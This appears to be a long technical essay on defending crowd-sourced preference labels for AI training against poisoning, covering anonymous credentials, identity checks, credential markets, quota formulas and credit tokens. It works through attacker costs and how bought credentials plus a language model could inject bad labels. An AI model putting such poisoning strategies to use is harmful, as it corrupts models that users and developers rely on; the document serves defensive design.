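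Device attestation uses hardware built into a phone or computer to prove that the device is genuine and runs approved software. Apple introduced its version, Private Access Tokens, in 2022, and gives each user a limited batch of one-use tokens. In 2023, Google abandoned a plan to bring device attestation to the web. *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* (Talwar, Jina and colleagues, 2024), an Apple paper, proposes anonymous, rate-limited device authentication for a system that trains models on data from people's devices. An owner of an approved phone hardly notices the check. An attacker needs another device for each extra quota, but someone who already owns a phone, a tablet and a laptop could get three.

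A government wallet would be harder to duplicate, though few Europeans can use one yet. The EU told its members to offer a digital identity wallet by 24 December 2026, but Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported in September that only three of the 27 countries had done so. Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) reports that a Latvian official expects the wallet in the first half of 2027 and considers it clear that practically no country will meet the deadline. The wallet will be voluntary, so a collector that requires one would exclude people who prefer not to have it. The issuer would also need an identifier that stays the same for each holder, because otherwise a rater could show the same valid identity card twice and receive two credentials.

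Proof of personhood aims to show that someone is a unique human without establishing their name. The best-known provider is World, whose Orb scans people's irises. EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) reports that the app became available in those countries in October 2026, but that people still have to visit an Orb for the strongest proof. World's foundation raised $52 million in July to extend the system across Zoom, Tinder and Docusign (Dina, 2026, *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*). In October it launched tools for banks and AI agents, which Singal (2026), in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*, describes as a defence against fraud. An attacker who wants 100 credentials would need about 100 people to visit an Orb, or to sell the proofs they already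 have. Honest raters also have to visit an Orb, and trust a private company with a scan of their eyes.

For paid work, the simplest way to give each person one credential is to use the annotation firm's own list of workers. The firm already knows whom it pays and may have checked their backgrounds, so enrolment requires almost nothing extra from the rater. To get several credentials, an attacker would have to get hired repeatedly under different names. But a firm that sells labels has a reason to invent workers, since more credentials would let it deliver more labels.

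Collectors of paid labels should start with this list and watch for that kind of cheating. Collectors who rely on volunteers have no such list, so they will probably have to combine several sources.

### Combining sources

Esiyok and colleagues describe passports, identity-checking companies and subscriber lists as imperfect alone but useful together. But if they are combined, someone could enrol once with a passport and again through a newspaper subscription, doubling her quota. To prevent this, they propose that the organisations that check identities, called verifiers, compare their lists using private set intersection, which finds the names on both lists and keeps the rest secret. The issuer can then cancel the duplicates. This works only if both lists record the same identifying details, such as name and date of birth.

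Separating the verifier from the issuer also improves privacy, since the issuer doesn't normally see the rater's passport. But a corrupt verifier could approve people who don't exist, so TrollThrottle audits approvals at random. After each approval, the issuer and the verifier calculate two hashes from values that neither side could choose alone. If the first L bits match, the verifier has to show the issuer its evidence for that person, which could include her passport. The chance of an audit is 1 in 2ᴸ, so if L is 5, the issuer audits about one approval in 32. At that rate, a verifier who invents 100 people has about a 4% chance of escaping every audit, but one who invents ten has a 73% chance.

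The audits fail if the issuer is corrupt too, because the issuer and verifier can together create any number of credentials. An extended version of TrollThrottle therefore publishes a signed record for each new member, so anyone can count how many people each verifier has approved. An AI developer buying labels could compare that count with the number of workers the annotation firm claims to employ.

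### PACT and the weakest source

Mozilla's proposal from June 2026, Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), would let many websites vouch for their users without revealing which site did so. Cloudflare, Google Chrome and Microsoft Edge are also working on it, and the group plans to submit it for standardisation, according to Tarre (2026), in *Cloudflare & browser rivals back privacy token standard*. It is a design for controlling access to websites, but a label collector could use the same arrangement:

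1. A site that knows something scarce about a rater, such as her paid subscription, acts as an Anchor. It gives her browser a batch of one-use tokens called Endorsements.
2. Her browser gives one Endorsement to a Moderator, which sets the rate limit. The collector could do this job itself.
3. The Moderator checks that the Endorsement comes from one of the Anchors it trusts, without learning which one, and returns a Credential with a starting balance.
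4. Her browser presents the Credential when she submits a label, and the Moderator updates the balance without seeing it.

Hiding the Anchor protects the rater. An Endorsement from a trade union's website, for example, would suggest that she belongs to the union, and a list of all her Anchors could be distinctive enough to identify her.

But the Moderator then has to give everyone the same starting access, even if some Anchors check people much more carefully than others. Suppose a collector would allow 20 labels a day after a passport check but only two after a phone check. If it accepts both, it has to start everyone at two, or start everyone at 20 and let an attacker get that allowance for 26 cents. The collector could put the two groups in separate pools, but it would then know which kind of check each rater had passed. PACT also lets Moderators change a rater's allowance later, based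 on her behaviour.

Hiding the source also makes duplicates harder to find. If a rater has Endorsements from three Anchors, the basic exchange would not stop her from trading them for three Credentials. Mozilla wants Endorsements to be hard to accumulate, which would make extra Credentials hard to get, but that is weaker than limiting each person to one.

Mozilla suggests identifying careless Anchors by having browsers attach an encrypted record of the Anchor they used. Several servers could then calculate how much abuse came through each Anchor without learning which one any particular user had. Abuse would be harder to measure in labels than in web traffic, because a collector often can't tell a hostile label from an honest disagreement.

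A critic on the blog ai.rud.is (2026) expects PACT to move abuse to the sites that issue tokens, where attackers would farm tokens in bulk. The critic fears that sites would then turn to hardware attestation, which PACT is supposed to avoid. The concern about farming is convincing because phone verification is cheap. Mozilla acknowledges that many details are unsettled and that the system still needs a thorough security analysis.

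### Lending, selling and stealing credentials

Even a perfect identity check at enrolment can't stop a real person from handing over the credential afterwards. Markets for similar goods already exist. TechRadar's *Dark Web cybercriminals are buying up ID to bypass KYC methods* reports that iProov, an identity-verification firm, found a group buying genuine documents and face images directly from their owners. FinTech Global's *Inside the verified account economy* (2025) describes a test purchase by Resistant AI, a fraud-detection firm, in the market for bank accounts that have already passed identity checks. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* lists a seller of TikTok accounts that appear to have cleared China's national identity check. iProov, Resistant AI and DomainTools all sell security products or research and benefit from alarming findings, but together their findings suggest that some raters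 would sell their credentials.

Selling a credential would also carry little risk, because nobody can trace a bad label to the seller as long as the buyer stays within the quota. A seller who normally sends five labels a day could even keep rating, by reserving five slots for herself and letting the buyer use the other 15.

The buyer can fill those slots with a language model instead of people, which gives bought credentials more influence than the same number of honest raters. In the earlier example, 100 honest raters would send 500 labels a day, while a program using 100 bought credentials could send 2,000. Proof of personhood doesn't prevent this, because it shows that a human enrolled, not that a human judged the answers. PACT would even let an AI agent carry its user's credentials, with the user accountable for what the agent does. That is sensible for browsing, but a collector that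 wants human opinions would need a separate rule against it.

Stealing a credential is less useful to an attacker than buying one, because the thief shares the owner's slots and can use only those she leaves unused. The owner may also notice that some of her own labels no longer count. Storing the secret key in a security chip, as the original version of DAA did, would make the key harder to copy, though the owner could still lend someone the whole device.

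TrollThrottle is more exposed to theft because it calculates the secret key from a login name and password. This lets people comment from any computer without carrying a key, but anyone who guesses the password gets the key. Esiyok and colleagues recommend long passwords or a second login step.

### New keys and repeated checks

An issuer that replaces its keys regularly, as Cliqz did, can repeat the identity check each time. Suppose the keys last three days and each renewal requires a new phone code. An attacker running ten credentials for ten days would need four codes for each, or 40 codes. At the US price, the attacker's cost would rise from $2.60 to $10.40. Honest raters would also have to enter four codes in ten days, which is a lot of trouble for them when it adds only $7.80 to the attacker's cost.

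The issuer also needs to keep a sensitive list of the people it has enrolled under the current keys. Without it, the same person could return for a second credential and another 20 labels.

In TrollThrottle, the issuer updates every valid credential each week without contacting the users, who keep the same secret keys. A tag depends on the secret key and the basename, so it should stay the same after the update. A rule such as one label per comparison could then last longer than a week, which isn't possible under the Cliqz system. If a user forgets her password and enrols again, the issuer stops renewing her old credential and the new one starts working the following week, so she doesn't get two daily quotas at once. However, her new key does reset any longer limit.

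### Screening people as they enrol

As Catarineu and colleagues suggest, the issuer can look for false raters at enrolment, without examining the anonymous data. It might notice 100 people joining from one internet address within an hour, or the same group renewing together every three days. It could also reject phone numbers from companies that rent them out in bulk. The Cambridge researchers attribute much of the gap between the two sellers' success rates to this kind of blocking, since platforms have learned to recognise virtual numbers. Numbers on physical SIM cards are much harder to distinguish from ordinary customers' numbers.

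Screening works better against an attacker who enrols quickly. A hundred enrolments in one afternoon may stand out, but ten spread over a month probably won't. Screening will also flag some honest people, such as students in one dormitory or annotators who share an office. The issuer should give them another way to prove who they are before turning them away.

### Who gets left out

Strict checks exclude some of the people whose opinions a developer may most want. Requiring a passport excludes people who don't have one, and requiring an Orb scan excludes people who live far from an Orb. Device attestation excludes people who can't afford an approved device or who choose to run their own software. Mozilla objects to it partly because access to the web could come to depend on expensive hardware from a few manufacturers. The labels would come disproportionately from people with money, identity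 documents and recent phones, and a model trained on those labels would learn those people's preferences.

Fear may keep other people from taking part. A rater who judges answers about her own government may be unwilling to show anyone a passport first, even with a mathematical proof that nobody can link it to her labels. Separating the verifier from the issuer helps a little, since she can choose an organisation she trusts, perhaps one in another country. If people like her stay away, the collector also has fewer honest labels to dilute the bad ones.

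Under PACT, people without an Endorsement can use existing methods, such as creating an account or solving a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that many websites use to block bots. But Mozilla reports that bots now solve these puzzles faster and more reliably than people do. If people who entered this way got the same quota as everyone else, attackers would use this route. The collector can see who enters this way, so it could give them a quota of one or two labels a day. They could still take part, but an attacker would need 1,000 to 2,000 such credentials to send 2,000 labels in a day.

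## Setting the quota when honest raters are few

An attacker may still get several credentials, however carefully the issuer checks people, but the collector can still control the quota, k. Lowering it reduces how many labels the attacker can send, but also discards labels from the most active honest raters. The protection this gives depends mainly on how many honest raters the collector has.

### The poison share and its floor

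Suppose an attacker has A credentials and uses the whole quota on each. Honest rater i would give hᵢ labels if there were no limit, so the collector accepts either hᵢ or k from that rater, whichever is smaller. The poison share is then:

p(k) = A × k ÷ (A × k + Σ min(hᵢ, k))

The Σ means a sum over all the honest raters. Dividing the top and bottom by k gives a more useful form:

p(k) = A ÷ (A + Σ min(hᵢ ÷ k, 1))

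Each attacking credential now counts as 1, and each honest rater counts as the fraction of the quota they use, so someone who gives 5 labels under a quota of 20 counts as a quarter. Lowering the quota, k, never reduces these fractions, so it never raises the poison share. Because no fraction can exceed 1, the share can't fall below A ÷ (A + H), where A is the number of attacking credentials and H is the number of honest raters who send at least one label. It reaches that minimum when all H raters fill the quota.

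For example, suppose 900 honest raters would each give 5 labels a day, another 100 would each give 100, and an attacker has 20 credentials. The last column repeats the calculation for 50 honest raters in the same proportions, 45 giving 5 labels and 5 giving 100.

| Quota (k) | Bad labels a day | Honest labels kept | Poison share, 1,000 honest raters | Poison share, 50 honest raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
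| 100 | 2,000 | 100% | 12.1% | 73% |
| 20 | 400 | 45% | 5.8% | 55% |
| 5 | 100 | 34% | 2.0% | 29% |
| 1 | 20 | 7% | 2.0% | 29% |

Cutting the quota from 100 to 5 removes most of the bad labels, but also two-thirds of the honest ones. Cutting it further to 1 discards most of the remaining honest labels without changing the share of labels that are bad. But it reduces the number of bad labels from 100 a day to 20, which would help if an attack depends on their number rather than their share.

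The floor also determines how many attacking credentials a collector can tolerate. To keep the attackers' share of the labels to 1%, it needs at least 99 honest raters for every attacking credential, and to keep it to 5%, at least 19. Under the 1% limit, a collector with 1,000 honest raters can tolerate 10 attacking credentials, but one with 50 can't tolerate any, because a single credential would supply about 2% of the labels or more.

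### When only fifty people rate each day

At the US price for phone verification, the 20 credentials in the example would cost about $5. With them, an attacker could supply at least 29% of a small project's labels, whatever daily quota the collector chose.

A longer period may help, because honest volunteers come and go while an attacker can return every day. Suppose the 50 honest raters are different people each day, so that 1,000 of them take part over 20 days. With a daily quota of 5, the attacker sends 2,000 labels over the 20 days and the collector accepts 5,000 honest ones, so the poison share is 29%. If the quota is 5 for the whole 20 days, the attacker can send only 100 labels while the collector still accepts 5,000 honest ones, and the share falls to 2.0%. The credentials would also have to last 20 days.

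Visitors to comparison sites tend to vote only occasionally. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports that Arena received about 240,000 votes from more than 90,000 users between April 2023 and January 2024, or fewer than three votes each on average. A credential with a quota of 20 votes a day could cast more in one day than the average visitor cast in those nine months. The site was then receiving 1,000 to 2,000 votes a day, so 20 such credentials could have added 400 votes, or 17% to 29% of the new daily total.

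Adding weekly and monthly limits to a daily one may also affect few more people. Esiyok and colleagues tested limits on Reddit comments from June 2019. A limit of 20 comments a day would have affected 206,855 of 6,619,612 users, or about 3%. Adding limits of 100 a week and 300 a month would have affected only 443 more, though the people already over the daily limit would have lost more comments. A monthly limit of 300 halves the number of labels an attacker can submit in a month by sending 20 every day.

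Honest raters can also be scarce on a particular subject, even in a large project. Suppose that 1% of the honest labels in the 1,000-rater example concern a certain company. With a quota of 5, that is 50 labels a day. An attacker who uses all 20 quotas on that company sends 100 labels, which is 67% of the labels on that subject, although the overall poison share is only 2%. The collector should do the calculation separately for any subject it especially wants to protect.

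### How unevenly volunteers contribute

In the example, the most active tenth of the honest raters supply 69% of the honest labels. Real projects can be similarly uneven. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes an open project in which more than 13,500 volunteers wrote and rated chatbot conversations for training models. A small number of them contributed a significant part of the dataset. The project encouraged this with points for completed tasks and daily, weekly and monthly leaderboards.

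Volunteers who classify astronomical images follow the same pattern. *Kilonova Seekers* (2024) reports that most people on its project completed between 1 and 10 classifications, while a few "power users" each completed thousands.

A minority of raters give most of the ratings on X's Community Notes, where volunteers rate explanatory notes attached to posts. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, analysed about 184 million ratings from 1.3 million people and found that 20% of raters gave about 80% of the ratings. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that the most active 1% of raters gave 23.1% and the most active 10% gave 61.5%.

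These proportions can replace the invented ones in the example. If 1,000 honest raters gave the same total of 14,500 labels a day, divided as in *Two Fault Lines*, the top 10 people would give about 335 each, the next 90 about 62 each, and the other 900 about 6 each. With 20 attacking credentials, the poison share would be 14.1% at a quota of 100, 5.0% at 20 and 2.0% at 5. These results are close to those in the first example but slightly optimistic, because the calculation gives everyone within a group the same number of labels. Many of the 900 would give only one or two, so the poison share at a quota of 5 would be somewhat above 2.0%.

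*3D Arena* (Ebert, 2025) studies a site where visitors compare three-dimensional objects made by competing models, which is closer to comparing a model's answers than rating notes on political posts is. In about a year, 8,096 users cast 123,243 votes. The median user cast 8 votes, and 61.6% of users cast 10 or fewer, 34.7% cast 11 to 50, and 3.7% cast more than 50.

Ebert takes this as a sign of broad participation with little reliance on "super voters". The published ranges are too wide to show whether this is right, because the busiest 3.7% could have cast anything from an eighth to two-thirds of the votes. The ranges do imply that a limit of 10 votes per person for the year would have kept roughly 35% to 59% of the honest votes, assuming all the users were honest. With 1,000 such users and 20 attacking credentials, the poison share would be between 2.2% and 3.7%, compared with a floor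 of 2.0%.

### Bias against noise

Researchers in differential privacy have studied a similar choice for years. Differential privacy protects people by adding random noise to a published result, so that nobody can confidently tell whether any one person's data went into it. The more data one person can contribute, the more noise it takes to hide them. Capping each person's contribution reduces the noise needed but biases the result, because heavy contributors count for less than they should.

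Amin, Kulesza and colleagues (2019), in *Bounding User Contributions*, show how to balance the two. Their simplest case is publishing a total. If T is the cap and ε is the privacy setting, with smaller values giving stronger privacy, then the expected error is at most:

T ÷ ε + Σ max(0, xᵢ − T)

The first term is the average size of the noise, and the second is the amount the cap removes, where xᵢ is what person i would contribute. Suppose the 1,000 honest raters would give 14,500 labels in total, and a collector wants to publish that total with ε set to 0.1. A cap of 100 adds noise of about 1,000 and removes nothing. A cap of 20 adds noise of about 200 but removes 8,000 labels, so it is far worse. Amin and colleagues prove that the best cap under this formula equals the contribution of the person whose rank from the top is 1 ÷ ε, rounded up. Here that is the tenth most active rater, who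 would give 100 labels, so the best cap is 100.

The best cap is lower when privacy is much stronger. If ε is 0.005, the best cap is 5, the number of ratings the 200th most active rater gives. No fixed rule, such as capping at the median, works for every level of privacy. Amin and colleagues confirmed this on 20 million film ratings from 138,000 people. Capping at the median or the 95th percentile was close to the best choice for one privacy setting but much worse for others.

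A collector worried about poisoning can adapt this reasoning, with bad labels in place of noise. Lowering the quota by one removes A bad labels, along with one honest label from each honest rater who was filling the quota. Suppose one bad label does as much harm as losing w honest labels. Lowering the quota is then worthwhile as long as fewer than w × A honest raters are filling it.

In the example, each step down from 100 to 5 removes 20 bad labels and 100 honest ones, which is worthwhile only if w is more than 5. Each step below 5 removes 20 bad labels and 1,000 honest ones, which is worthwhile only if w is more than 50. A quota of 5 is therefore right for any w between 5 and 50. No one seems to have measured w for preference labels, but the rule at least shows when its exact value matters.

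Amin and colleagues find that, when training a model, the bias from a cap depends on how much of the data it keeps and how much people differ. If everyone's labels followed the same pattern, a cap would make the dataset smaller without biasing it. When people differ, no cap removes both the bias and the noise, however much data there is. Northeastern University's *A Bias-Variance-Privacy Trilemma for Statistical Estimation* describes a related proof that no method of estimating averages can guarantee low bias, low variance and low privacy loss for every kind of data.

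Later work has improved the choice of cap without removing the trade-off. *Algorithms for bounding contribution for histogram estimation under user-level privacy* (2022) gives a method for counting items in fixed categories that comes within a factor of two of the best cap. *Bounding User Contributions for User-Level Differentially Private Mean Estimation* (2025) identifies the strategy with the smallest worst-case error for averages, without assuming how the data are distributed. Some of its strategies limit the values people submit as well as how many they submit, but limiting values would do little for a preference label, which usually has only two.

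*Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* (2024) points out that to enforce a cap, a data holder normally needs to keep detailed identifying information that it could otherwise delete. With anonymous credentials, the collector can enforce the cap without ever having that information. But it can't use gentler methods, such as accepting all of a heavy rater's labels and giving each one less weight, because it doesn't know which labels came from the same person.

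### Whose opinions a low quota favours

A low quota shifts influence from the most active raters to everyone else. In the example, the 100 heavy raters supply 69% of the honest labels under a quota of 100, 31% under a quota of 20, and 10% under a quota of 5, which equals their share of the honest raters.

Whether this is an improvement depends on who the heavy raters are. Nudo and colleagues found that the most active raters on Community Notes were also the most politically polarised. When they reran X's published algorithm without the 10 most active raters, 4,587 of 152,565 notes (3%) lost their "helpful" status. Removing the top 10,000, fewer than 1% of raters, changed the results much more. A cap would have a smaller effect than removal, because it would keep some of each person's ratings. Nudo and colleagues suggest studying caps in future research.

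On other projects, the heavy contributors may be the people the collector most needs to keep. Most of the power users on *Kilonova Seekers* were also among the most active in its discussion forum, where they asked questions and helped others. A low quota could also remove most of the data on a rare subject or language. The French government's comparison site, compar:IA, had collected only 259 prompts in Latin by February 2026 (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026, *compar:IA*). If two or three enthusiasts submitted most of them, a quota of 5 could leave almost no Latin.

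High activity is also a poor sign of dishonesty. Esiyok and colleagues found a cricket fan on Reddit who averaged 96 comments a day and posted 928 during a single World Cup match. They also cite a journalist who contacted accounts that researchers had classified as bots and found that many were run by real people, who posted well over 150 political messages a day. Esiyok and colleagues conclude that no limit can separate trolls from enthusiasts.

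### Estimating the numbers and choosing k

To use the formula, a collector needs to know how many honest raters it has and how much they contribute, which is difficult if they are anonymous. compar:IA requires no account and keeps only short-term session identifiers. By February 2026 it had received more than 300,000 visitors and 250,000 votes, but those totals don't show how many people voted or how often. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) had to treat the site's votes as independent because it couldn't account for repeat voters. When compar:IA surveyed people who had requested its datasets, 8 of the 25 who replied said they had used them to train models.

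The software in the design by Catarineu and colleagues picks numbered slots at random, so each slot contains roughly the same number of tags and the collector can't tell from them how the number of labels varies across raters. If everyone used their slots in order, the collector could in principle work out the whole distribution, because the number of tags in the first slot would equal the number of active raters, the number in the second would equal the number who gave at least two labels, and so on.

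A safer method would be for each rater's software to send a separate anonymous report once a day, at a random time, of whether she gave 1 to 5 labels the day before, 6 to 19, or the full 20. The report would have its own basename, with a limit of one per credential, so an attacker with 20 credentials could send only 20 false reports. No one has tested this design.

The collector could then set the quota as follows:

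1. Run a trial with a high quota for a few weeks, without training on the labels. The reports during the trial would need more ranges, to show how much the keenest raters would give.
2. Assume a value for A, based on what credentials cost and how much an attacker might spend. Past cases may help too. Ebert's site flagged 31 of its 8,096 accounts because their votes differed sharply from everyone else's, though some may have belonged to honest people with unusual taste, and a careful attacker might have escaped notice.
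3. Subtract A from the number of credentials that sent reports to estimate H, and calculate the floor, A ÷ (A + H). If the floor is above the share of bad labels the model can tolerate, no quota will be low enough. The collector has to find more raters, make enrolment stricter or use a longer period.
4. Otherwise, choose the highest k that keeps the poison share within the limit, because it preserves the most honest labels. In the example with 1,000 honest raters, a limit of 5% allows a quota of 16, which keeps 42% of the honest labels. A limit of 2% requires a quota of 5.
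5. Repeat the calculation with A doubled. With 40 attacking credentials, the floor in the example rises to 3.8%, so a collector that chose a quota of 5 to stay under 2% would have no margin for error.

After that, the collector should watch how many raters report reaching the quota. If the number rises slowly, honest raters may simply have become more active, and the collector could consider a higher quota. If 50 more raters reach it overnight, an attacker may have started using new credentials, and the issuer should look at recent enrolments before anyone raises the quota.

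*Click Without Compromise* (2024), a design for measuring online advertising, uses a differentially private method to recalculate its cap every day from the number of contributions per person. Daily changes would be risky for preference labels, since an attacker with enough credentials could report heavy use and push the quota up. A collector could instead review the quota once a month and compare the reports with the number of labels it has accepted. An attacker who fills 20 daily quotas of 20 labels but reports the lowest range of use for each would leave at least 300 labels a day unaccounted for.

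## Charging for rating tasks that differ in cost

A plain quota counts every label equally, however much work it takes. Pressing thumbs up takes about a second, while comparing two programs properly may take an hour, because the rater must read both, run them and look for bugs. If the rater is a programmer who earns $60 an hour, the time for the comparison costs $60 and the time for the thumbs-up less than two cents. These figures are assumptions, since developers publish very little about how long raters take or how much raters earn per label.

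Suppose 40 experts compare programs for a collector and give 5 labels each a day, or 200 in total. Every credential has a general quota of 100 labels a day, because the most active users click thumbs up or down nearly that often. Three attackers use their whole quotas on program comparisons, so they supply 300 of the 500 comparison labels, or 60%. If the collector limits each credential to 5 program comparisons a day, the attackers can send only 15, and their share falls to 7%. This limit doesn't affect the experts, since none of them wanted to send more than 5.

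### Separate quotas or one balance

The simplest way to set such a limit is to include the task type in the basename and give each type its own range of slots. A program comparison could use ⟨label-program, 2026-12-05, 3⟩, with slots from 0 to 4, and a thumbs-up could use ⟨label-thumb, 2026-12-05, 71⟩, with slots from 0 to 99.

Separate quotas are weak because an attacker can use all of them in full. Suppose honest users also give 4,000 thumbs a day. The three attackers can send 15 program comparisons and 300 thumbs, which is 7% of each. If the collector has ten task types with similar limits, the attackers can supply 7% of the ratings for all ten. Hardly any honest rater could use every quota in full, since five program comparisons alone take five hours.

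A single balance would force the attackers to choose which tasks to target. Suppose each credential gets 100 credits a day, a thumbs-up uses 1 and a program comparison uses 20. The attackers can still supply up to 7% of the program comparisons, but then they have no credits left for thumbs-ups. If each of them sends three comparisons and 40 thumbs-ups, they supply 4.3% of the comparisons and 2.9% of the thumbs-ups. If they spread their credits evenly over ten task types, they supply about 0.7% of each.

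But an attacker who cares about only one task gets 7% of that task under either system. A balance therefore helps mainly against broad attacks, such as making everything a model writes more long-winded. For a collector with two or three task types, separate quotas are probably good enough, and DAA with basenames can already enforce them.

A balance can also restrict honest raters. An expert who clicks one thumbs-up in the morning has 99 credits left, enough for only four comparisons. Raising the balance to 119 solves this by adding 19 credits for thumbs, which are too few for a sixth comparison.

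### Several tags for one label

A collector can imitate a balance with ordinary tags by requiring 20 tags for each program comparison. A credential with 100 slots then covers 100 thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, five comparisons, or a mixture. The overhead is tolerable for a task that takes an hour. Verifying 20 DAA signatures would take about 136 milliseconds at the speed Cliqz measured, and 20 ARC tags would take up about 20 kilobytes.

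With DAA, however, the collector can see the slot numbers, and it can learn far more from 20 of them together than from one. A rater never uses a slot twice, so her five comparisons use five sets of 20 slots that don't overlap. Sets picked at random by two different raters have only about a 1 in 150 chance of not overlapping. If the collector takes one of her labels and looks for others that share no slot with it, it will find her other four and, on average, only one or two from the other 39 experts, so her labels are effectively linkable.

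The collector could avoid this by dividing the slots into five fixed blocks and requiring a whole block for each comparison. ARC avoids it by hiding the slot numbers, and blind RSA tokens avoid it because they don't have any.

*MoLE Protocols* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026) describes a way to spend credits using fewer tokens. The draft is part of a design with the same Anchors and Moderators as PACT. In its Budget Privacy Pass method, tokens come in values of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. A rater could spend 20 credits by handing over a 16 and a 4, or hand over a 32 and receive new tokens worth 12 as change.

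The tokens a rater spends and the change she receives can reveal something about her balance, so her software may have to send dummy tokens to hide the pattern. A collector could avoid most of this problem by setting every price at a power of two. If a program comparison costs 16 credits and everyone pays with a single 16-credit token, the payment reveals nothing about a rater's remaining balance. Schlesinger and colleagues recommend the method only for coarse balances, at sites that already issue Privacy Pass tokens. For finer balances, they prefer Anonymous Credit Tokens.

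### How Anonymous Credit Tokens work

Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) keep the whole balance in one token, which the collector replaces each time the rater spends credits. Schlesinger and Katz (2026) specify the scheme in *Anonymous Credit Tokens*, an IETF draft first published in August 2025. In their example, a company sells 1,000 credits for using its service, but the steps are the same for a rater who gets 100 credits a day.

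To get her token, the rater's software picks two random numbers, n and r. The first will be the token's tag, and the second hides it. The software sends the issuer a commitment to both:

C = H₂ⁿ × H₃ʳ

The issuer decides on a balance of 100 and signs it together with the commitment:

A = (G × H₁¹⁰⁰ × H₄ᵈ × C)^(1/(e + x))

G and the four H values are fixed and public, d is a number that stands for the date, e is random, and x is the issuer's private key. The issuer knows the balance at this point but hasn't seen the tag. The issuer also proves that it used its published key, because otherwise it could sign a rater's token with a special key and recognise the token later.

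When the rater submits a program comparison, her software reveals the tag n and the price, 20. It disguises the signature and proves that it holds a valid token with that tag and today's date. To prove that her balance covers the price without revealing the balance, it writes the remainder, 80, as seven binary digits, 1010000, and sends a separate commitment to each digit. It then proves that every digit is 0 or 1, and that the number they form plus 20 equals the balance in the token. Seven binary digits can only represent numbers from 0 to 127, so a rater with 10 credits can't spend 20, because her remainder would be −10.

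One of the commitments also contains a new random tag. The collector checks that it has never seen the old tag, stores it, and multiplies the digit commitments together in the right proportions. It then signs the result, a commitment to the new balance and the new tag, without seeing either. Her software now has a token worth 80 credits. If she gives a thumbs-up next, the collector sees a new tag and a deduction of 1 credit, but can't tell that the token used to be worth 100 credits or that its owner has just compared two programs.

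The token takes up 192 bytes whatever its balance. A payment takes 32 × (14 + 4L) bytes, where L is the number of binary digits, so seven digits need 1,344 bytes, about a fifteenth of the data for 20 ARC tags. Even an attacker with unlimited computing power can't link old payments, so quantum computers don't threaten unlinkability in ACT as they do in ARC, although they could still forge tokens.

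The collector still sees the price, the time and the number d. If the issuer secretly gave one rater a unique value of d, it could track her all day, because each new token carries the same value as the last. Her software should therefore accept only a value that everyone shares, such as the date. Using the date also makes the token expire, so the software has to fetch a new one each day, preferably at a random time.

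### One payment at a time

The rater can't spend credits again until the reply to her first spend arrives, because the reply contains what she needs to build her next token. *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Meunier, 2026) presents this as an advantage over ARC, whose tags a client can send in parallel. If two people hold copies of the same ACT token, only the first to spend it succeeds. A rater who sells half her quota and keeps rating would therefore have to pass the current token back and forth with the buyer.

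Selling the whole token is easier. ACT allows a payment of zero, which leaves the balance unchanged but replaces the tag. Schlesinger and Katz suggest this as a safe way to transfer a token. A buyer who makes a zero payment straight away can be sure the seller has no working copy.

The waiting should rarely matter to an honest rater as long as she pays when she submits a label. If she paid when she opened a program comparison, and the collector held its reply until she finished, she couldn't rate anything else for an hour. The one advantage of paying early is that the collector can return some of the credits. If one of the programs turned out to be broken, the collector could return 19 of the 20 credits it had charged.

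Waiting also creates a privacy risk. Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier (2026) point out in *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* that a client in the middle of a payment can't answer a request for another. A dishonest collector could delay its reply to one label and watch which other session stops responding. Software that sends queued labels as fast as the replies come back would reveal a similar pattern, so it should wait a random time between labels.

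The collector can also refuse to send a new token. Schlesinger and Meunier want websites to be able to cut off abusive visitors this way. A collector of opinions should use this power very sparingly, because a rater could lose her balance for the rest of the day over a label the collector dislikes.

### When the connection breaks

An honest rater can lose her remaining credits by accident too. Suppose she spends one credit on her first thumbs-up of the day and her connection fails before the reply arrives. Her old token is no longer safe to use and she never received the new one, so she can't spend her other 99 credits. With DAA or ARC, she would lose one slot from the same fault.

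Schlesinger and Meunier allow the collector to store its replies and deliver them late, but also to delete them after a time limit. A rater who misses the limit has to apply for a new credential. In the architecture draft, Schlesinger and colleagues recommend that the rater's software discard a token if it can't determine whether the token is still valid. This protects the rater's privacy, but she loses her credits.

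For labels, the collector should keep every reply until the end of the day. The rater's software could then resend the same message, and the collector would return the stored reply without counting the label twice. A thief who copied the message couldn't use the reply, because building the new token requires secret numbers that never left the rater's device. Each reply contains 160 bytes, so 20 million labels a day would need about 3.2 gigabytes of storage.

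The issuer shouldn't hand out a replacement balance on the same day. An attacker could receive the reply, claim it got lost, and end up with two balances. The issuer can't check the claim because it can't link the claim to any payment.

### How ready ACT is

Like ARC, ACT requires the issuer's private key to check a payment, which is awkward when one company enrols the raters and another collects their labels. The standard is also unfinished, and its February 2026 draft was valid only until 17 August. Schlesinger's IETF presentation, *Anonymous Credit Tokens Privacy Pass Integration*, reported that Cloudflare and Google were exploring ACT for limiting requests from AI agents. But the July draft of *MoLE Protocols* still didn't define how a website would tell a client what to pay. A collector that wants to give raters a balance soon could build one from blind RSA tokens and charge 20 of them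 for a program comparison.

### Should the price follow effort or influence?

How well a balance works depends on how much each task deducts from it. The obvious basis for the deduction is the rater's effort, because it seems fair that an hour's work should use up more of the quota than a click. The alternative is the label's influence on the model, which can be roughly measured by the share of a task's data that one label supplies. With 200 honest program comparisons and 4,000 honest thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings a day, one comparison is 20 times as large a share of its task's data as one thumbs rating, so it should use up 20 times as much of the quota.

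The table tests both on the example. Each percentage assumes that the three attackers put everything they have into that one task.

| Basis of price | Thumbs-up | Program comparison | Daily balance | Attackers' share of comparisons | Attackers' share of thumbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every label costs the same | 1 | 1 | 100 | 60% | 7% |
| Effort, in seconds | 1 | 3,600 | 18,000 | 7% | 93% |
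| Influence | 1 | 20 | 100 | 7% | 7% |

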